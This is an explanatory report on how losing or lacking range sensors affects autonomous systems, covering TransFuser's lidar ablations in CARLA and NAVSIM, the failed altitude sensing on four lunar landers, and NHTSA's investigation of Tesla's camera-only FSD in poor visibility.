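In *TransFuser* (2022), Chitta, Prakash and colleagues tested driving itself with a network, also called TransFuser, that takes camera and lidar data and outputs the car's next four waypoints. They also built Latent TransFuser, which has the same structure but receives a fixed grid of numbers in place of the lidar data. Both learned by imitating an expert program in the driving simulator CARLA.

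The driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

The tests used the 36 Longest6 routes, which have very dense traffic, and the 100 secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard. Each result comes from three trained networks working together.

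| Routes | Version | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 | With lidar | 47.3 | 93% | 0.50 |
| Longest6 | Without lidar | 37.3 | 95% | 0.38 |
| Leaderboard | With lidar | 61.2 | 87% | 0.71 |
| Leaderboard | Without lidar | 45.2 | 66% | 0.72 |

The version without lidar scored about a fifth lower on Longest6 because it hit more vehicles, 3.7 per kilometre against 2.5, though it got just as far. On the leaderboard it scored about a quarter lower because it completed much less of each route. Its infraction multiplier there was about the same despite the shorter distance, so it probably also committed more infractions per kilometre.

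The gap almost disappears in another of their experiments. Averaged over three separately trained networks on Longest6, TransFuser scored 52.6 and the version without lidar 50.1. The same trained network could score anywhere from 44 to 59 when it repeated the routes, so a difference of 2.5 points means little. But both cars used lidar to stop if anything appeared in a small area just ahead, so the experiment didn't test driving entirely without it.

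This simple brake may have been the most valuable use of lidar for the camera-based driver. Leaving it on all the time, instead of only when the car was creeping forward after a long stop, raised that driver's score from 42.2 to 50.0 on Longest6 and from 42.4 to 47.1 on the leaderboard. The same change lowered TransFuser's leaderboard score from 50.6 to 41.9, because the car completed less of its routes.

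Lidar can also make driving worse if the network combines it poorly with the cameras. Two designs that merged the same sensors in other ways scored 22.5 and 27.3 on Longest6, well below the 37.3 of the version without lidar.

Such differences in design make ranking systems by score a poor way to judge how much lidar helps. *LFP* (2024) lists driving scores on long routes in one CARLA town. Camera-only systems score from 7.8 to 44.8, and systems with lidar score from 31.0 to 91.1. But the systems span five years and differ in their networks and training methods, and TransFuser has the lowest score of those with lidar.

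### A test on real recordings

*NAVSIM* (2024) compares the same two versions of TransFuser on about 12,000 moments from real drives, chosen because simply continuing straight ahead at the same speed would go badly. The network receives the recorded sensor data and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan, while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score is

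(no collision × stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance in time + 2 × comfort) / 12

The two terms on the left are usually 0 or 1, so hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian normally reduces the score to zero. A plan that gets 1 on both terms, keeps a safe distance, is comfortable and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 92%.

TransFuser scored 84.0% with lidar and 83.8% without it, a smaller difference than the one caused by retraining the same network with different random starting values. The cameras clearly mattered, since a network that received only the car's own motion and a direction to turn scored 65.6%. Human drivers scored 94.8%.

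The researchers suspect that the wide front camera provides most of the information needed for this test. The score excludes some collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, so sensing what is behind the car helps less. Each plan also lasts only four seconds and starts from a recorded position, so small errors can't build up as they would over a 1.5 km route in CARLA. This may be one reason lidar helped more in CARLA.

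TransFuser scored lower with short-range lidar than with no lidar. Its score fell to 79.1% when the researchers trained it with lidar data limited to 16 m in every direction. They suspect the limit disrupted two additional tasks the network learned from, detecting objects and labelling the road, because both use the lidar's grid.

Both comparisons involve cars built without lidar, so they measure the effect of lacking the information lidar provides. Neither tests what happens when a TransFuser that has learned to use lidar loses it. If TransFuser responds as the detectors did, it could then do much worse than a car that never had lidar.

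### Why detection and driving scores can disagree

A large drop in mAP may have little effect on driving because mAP counts every labelled object in range, whether or not it is in the car's way, and gives all ten object classes equal weight. If a detector missed every traffic barrier but still found everything else, its mAP would fall by up to a tenth of the maximum score, but a car on an open road would drive just as well.

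Exact distance is also often more important for mAP than for a driver. A camera-based detector that places a lorry at 42 m instead of 40.5 m fails under the two strictest distance limits, but the car would slow down for the lorry either way.

A moving car also gets more than one chance to detect an object. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a lidar-only detector missed an object after losing 90% of its points, then found it five recorded frames later, when the car was closer. At two frames a second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds, which is harmless in slow traffic but dangerous at high speed.

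Some planners hardly need a list of objects. TransFuser learns to detect vehicles as an extra task during training, but it computes its waypoints directly from the merged features. NAVSIM reports that TransFuser still scored 84.0% when trained without the detection task.

Conversely, a tiny change in detection can ruin a drive. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and a detector misses one more of them, its mAP falls by only about 0.01 points. If that pedestrian is crossing in front of the car, the collision halves the route's driving score in CARLA and reduces the scene's score in NAVSIM to zero. Similarly, a single false detection in the car's lane barely changes mAP but can keep the car from finishing its route.

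## What has happened when vehicles in service lost or gave up range sensors?

Four robotic spacecraft tried to land on the Moon between 2023 and 2025 without usable altitude readings for some or all of the descent. Two crashed and two tipped over. These landings show step by step how a range-sensing problem can destroy a vehicle. Tesla began giving up radar in 2021, and its driver-assistance system now relies on cameras alone. The US road-safety regulator is investigating nine crashes in which that system may have failed to detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras' view. The Tesla case is harder to interpret because the sensors that failed were cameras, and nobody knows how the same cars would have done with radar.

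### Why a lander needs to measure its altitude

A lander has to lose almost all its speed just above the ground. It runs out of fuel if it slows down too early and crashes if it slows down too late. Software estimates the lander's speed and position from a motion sensor called an inertial measurement unit, but the estimate drifts. Over a five-minute descent, a constant error of 0.001 m/s² in measured vertical acceleration would put the estimated altitude off by 45 m. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the surface so that the software can correct the estimate.

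All four landers used conventional software, not learned policies, so their preparation for a fault came from design and testing instead of training.

| Lander | Problem | Did the software recognise it? | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ispace's first lander, April 2023 | Software rejected correct readings | No, it diagnosed a sensor fault that did not exist | Motion sensor | Ran out of fuel high above the surface and fell |
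| Odysseus, February 2024 | A safety switch had disabled the rangefinders | No, engineers found it in orbit | Motion sensor and camera, after a patch failed | Landed too fast and tipped over, but worked for about a week |
| Athena, March 2025 | Noisy readings | Unclear, but engineers saw the noise in orbit | Camera navigation | Hit the surface at 10–13 m/s and tipped over |
| Resilience, June 2025 | Valid readings came too late | Probably | None described | Crashed |

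### A correct reading that the software rejected

The first lander built by ispace, a Japanese company, rejected data from a rangefinder that was working properly. According to ispace's (2023) analysis of the flight data, the lander passed over the rim of a crater on its way to the landing site, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The rangefinder correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. The new readings differed from the software's own estimate by more than it allowed, so the software blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

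Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimated altitude is 8 km when the lander crosses the rim and the rangefinder reads 11 km. If the software rejects any reading more than 1 km from the estimate, it discards this one and continues with the motion sensor alone, so the estimate is never corrected. Later readings are also about 3 km above the estimate, so the software would reject them even if it checked each one.

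When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. The crater rim accounts for about 3 km of that error. The rest may have built up afterwards, with nothing to correct the motion sensor, but ispace does not break the error down. The lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s, so the remaining 5 km would have taken well over an hour. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out. SpaceNews reports that it then hit the surface at more than 100 m/s, which fits a fall of several kilometres in lunar gravity.

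Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told SpaceNews that the filter was meant to make the control system more robust if a sensor failed. It resembles the check that detects a frozen lidar by comparing each reading with an expected distance. Both checks depend on the expected value being right, and here the software's expected value did not account for the cliff.

The software might have saved the lander by comparing the rangefinder's and motion sensor's rates of descent instead of their altitudes. After the jump, a working rangefinder over fairly level ground should show the same rate as the motion sensor, even if the two altitudes differ by 3 km, while a broken one is unlikely to. The software could also have predicted the jump from a stored map of the terrain along the route.

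ispace had moved the landing site from a plain with few craters to the inside of a crater after the main design review in February 2021. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. The company calls the software error the most likely cause, and the recorded jump in altitude supports that. It responded by revising the software and widening the range of simulated landings.

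### Odysseus and the missing flag

Odysseus, a lander built by the Texas company Intuitive Machines, reached lunar orbit with its rangefinders disabled. Their lasers could injure people's eyes, so they had a physical safety switch, and nobody had set it for flight. The team could not change the switch from Earth. According to The Space Review's *The phases of lunar lander success, revisited* (2024), they found the problem almost by luck, when engineers turned the rangefinders on early to check an orbit that was more elliptical than planned. Otherwise they would have discovered it about five minutes before landing.

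Odysseus also carried an experimental NASA instrument, the Navigation Doppler Lidar, which measures altitude and speed. The engineers decided to use two of its lasers in place of the rangefinders, which meant converting its data to the right format and correcting for the lasers' different angles. Tim Crain, the company's chief technology officer, said such a change would normally take a month and his team made it in an hour and a half. They delayed the landing by one orbit, about two hours, to finish it.

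The day after the landing, the company said it believed the replacement had worked. Five days later it announced that the software had never used the data. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA and IM Agree* reports that the original rangefinder attached a flag to each measurement to mark it as valid. The patch supplied the measurements without the flag, so the navigation software ignored them. A check that protected the software from bad data had also excluded good data from a source the designers had not planned for. The opposite problem occurs when a robot treats missing depth pixels as real distances.

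Because it lacked altitude data, Odysseus landed using its motion sensor and a navigation system that tracks its position in camera images. It came down at about 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s while moving sideways at about 1 m/s, broke at least one leg and tipped over. A slope of about 12° at the landing site may also have contributed to the fall. The lander still sent data for about a week.

The causes of the rangefinder failure and the failed patch are both known. Aerospace America (2025) reports that the company added checks of the switch before its next mission and allowed more time in orbit to calibrate the lasers.

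### Athena's noisy altimeter

Those changes worked as intended on Athena, the company's second lander. Its rangefinder was on, and engineers found a problem with it before the descent. The instrument recorded a signal even when its laser was not firing. The team tried for three orbits to get clean measurements but failed.

The team could have stayed in orbit for up to 11 more days to keep trying to fix the noisy range data. But the Moon turns beneath an orbiting spacecraft, so waiting would have moved the landing site outside the area covered by Athena's crater maps. The camera navigation system needed those maps to track the lander's horizontal position. The team chose to land while the maps still covered the site and hoped the noise would change as Athena descended.

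The noise did not clear up. Athena hit the surface at 10 to 13 m/s while its software estimated its altitude at about 400 m. That impact speed is equivalent to a fall of 5 to 9 m on Earth, compared with about half a metre for Odysseus's 3 m/s. Athena ended up on its side near the edge of a crater and sent data for less than an hour.

Athena, which had noisy altitude readings, hit the ground much harder than Odysseus, which had none that its software could use. This would make sense if wrong range data can be worse than no data. But it is unclear from the published accounts how much of the noisy signal Athena's software used, and the landings differed in other ways, including that Athena landed about 160 km from the Moon's south pole, in long shadows and dim light.

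*Here's why the private Athena lunar lander toppled over on the moon* (Wall, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, named three causes: the light, the altimeter noise and trouble recognising craters. The crater maps came from photographs taken about 100 km up, which did not show how the craters would look from lower down in polar light, so the backup for the altimeter was also working badly.

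The company knows that the altimeter signal was noisy but has not confirmed the cause. Crain told Aerospace America that the lens showed no sign of dust or contamination, so the team suspected the detector. Tests were still under way at the time.

For its third lander, Intuitive Machines has added a second set of laser rangefinders from a different supplier, a speed sensor that does not depend on lighting, and a larger library of crater maps. The lander will make 12 orbits instead of three before descending. The company also planned to test the rangefinders on an aeroplane and a helicopter. Using two suppliers should help if one design has a faulty detector, but dust near the surface could still affect both sets at once because both use lasers.

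None of this has yet been tried on the Moon. The mission had not yet flown in mid-November 2026, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), and Astrospace.it's *La missione IM-3 di Intuitive Machines porterà sulla Luna un nuovo retroriflettore* puts it in 2027.

### Resilience and the late reading

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed for a different reason from its first. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder delivered valid measurements later than planned, so the lander could not slow down in time. About 190 m above the surface, it was still falling at 42 m/s.

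At that speed it would have reached the ground in about 4.5 seconds without further braking. To stop within 190 m, it would have had to slow down by

v² / (2h) = 42² / (2 × 190) ≈ 4.6 m/s²

The engine also had to cancel lunar gravity, another 1.6 m/s², so it would have needed almost four times the thrust required to hover. A correct altitude reading can therefore come too late to be of much use.

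The company described the readings as late, which suggests that the software could distinguish valid measurements from invalid ones and so could detect when it had no valid ones. The company's analysis describes no second sensor that could have supplied the altitude in the meantime. If there was none, detecting the fault would have helped very little, because the lander could not stop and wait.

ispace established from the flight data that the fault lay in the rangefinder hardware and not in the guidance software, engine or power supply. It found no sign that the instrument pointed the wrong way or that the lander was tilted abnormally. That left two likely explanations, that the rangefinder deteriorated during the flight or that it had never performed as well as the company expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company had narrowed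 the hardware problem to four possible factors without settling on one.

ispace said the software corrections from its first mission had worked, but they could not help with a rangefinder that supplied no valid data. The company then set up an outside review, sought more help from Japan's space agency, and decided to reselect its landing sensors and test them more. It estimated the added cost for its next two missions at up to 1.5 billion yen, or about $10 million.

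### Why Tesla gave up radar and ultrasonic sensors

Tesla chose to give up range sensors, whereas the landers lost sensors that their builders wanted to use. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y, and dropped the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article that AI wrote from public information, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has publicly argued that data from different sensors can conflict and that the resulting ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. According to the article, Tesla fitted a more precise radar of its own design to some Model S and Model X cars, then gave it up on the grounds that radar added more noise than useful signal to the whole system.

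ispace's first lander gives some support to the argument about conflict between sensors. It had two altitude estimates that disagreed, and its software used the wrong one. But removing the rangefinder would not have saved the lander, because the wrong estimate came from the motion sensor. The lander needed a better way to choose between the two estimates. Disagreement is also useful as a sign that one of the sensors may have failed.

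Musk's view of radar may also have been more qualified than his public statements. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, says he accepted in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available. If this third-hand account is right, he objected partly to the quality of the radars available at the time.

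Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a method called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the performance loss from glare. Even if this works as described, it would help less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

### The US investigation

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's system for steering, braking and accelerating under a driver's supervision. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles at the time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car hit and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

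NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026 NHTSA narrowed it to a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. When Tesla began to give up radar, it developed software to do both, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

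An alert that late is almost useless. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a driver who needs two seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s² must get the alert at least 95 m, or 3.8 seconds, before reaching a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The finding also suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

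In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often the detector misses poor visibility or raises a false alarm. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may find false alarms less annoying with a less intrusive alert, but they may also respond more slowly to real ones. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to step in. It also quotes Musk's public claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asks whether it is accurate.

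NHTSA also requested the tests and internal messages behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was or whether later software removed the need for radar.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about this document, the individual crashes, and the company's tests before and after it stopped using radar. The agency appears to have announced no recall or other outcome since then, and the case was still open in early December 2026. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla released version 15 of FSD in November with changes to how the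 car controls its speed in bad weather.

### Would radar have prevented the crashes?

The investigation concerns cameras that could not provide a usable view and software that failed to detect the problem, not a radar failure. Tesla designed its current system to drive on cameras alone, so a car running it is closer to an agent built without a range sensor than to one that lost its range sensor after training. The ultrasonic sensors are barely relevant, because they measure distances of a few metres and serve mainly for parking.

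Radar could well have helped, because fog barely affects it and glare does not affect it at all. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses, it found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar can measure the distance to a vehicle ahead directly. It could also have helped with the warning, since a strong radar echo where the cameras show an empty road suggests that the cameras are blinded.

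It is unclear whether radar would have prevented any particular crash. Software that combined camera and radar data might have rejected the radar echo as false, much as ispace's software rejected its altimeter's readings. A better detector of camera problems might also have prevented some of the crashes without radar, by slowing the car down or alerting the driver sooner. Both could be worthwhile, but nine crashes are too few to show how much either would help.

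### What nine crashes and four landings leave out

None of these cases has a control, such as a second Athena descent with noise-free altimeter readings or a Tesla from the investigation driving through the same fog with radar on. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed successfully on the Moon in the same month as Athena, but that does not show how Blue Ghost would have coped with the noise in Athena's altimeter readings.

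Successes are also much less visible than failures, so studying crashes alone can show how a safeguard fails but not how often it works. If a lander's software correctly ignores a bad altimeter reading and the lander touches down safely, its builder has little reason to publish an investigation. NHTSA's list contains no cases in which FSD detected fog, slowed down and handed control to the driver.

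To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had driven on FSD in poor visibility. It can't use the number of cars instead, because some may rarely use FSD and others may never encounter fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate fog from clear weather. Even with perfect mileage data, the rate would have a wide margin of error, because a count of nine crashes is statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 4 to 17.

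The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla's automatic system receives no data. The most serious crashes could therefore be the most likely to be missing from the count.

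Early accounts of a single event can also be wrong. Odysseus's fallback to a replacement lidar failed, but for five days after the landing, reports said engineers had used it to rescue the mission. A NASA official even described the instrument as proven in operation.

Comparing whole fleets would provide more data, and it may become easier as lidar spreads. 试驾备忘录 reports that most leading Chinese carmakers now combine several kinds of sensor, and that some models costing around 100,000 yuan have lidar. But a Chinese car with lidar and a Tesla without it also differ in their software, their cameras, the roads and weather they encounter, and how closely their drivers supervise them. Any of these differences could explain a lower crash rate in either fleet. A fairer comparison would use one manufacturer's cars on the same roads, with the same software apart from the parts that handle the extra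 sensor. Tesla may have records close to this from 2021, when it had cars with and without radar on the road. NHTSA has asked for any such comparisons.
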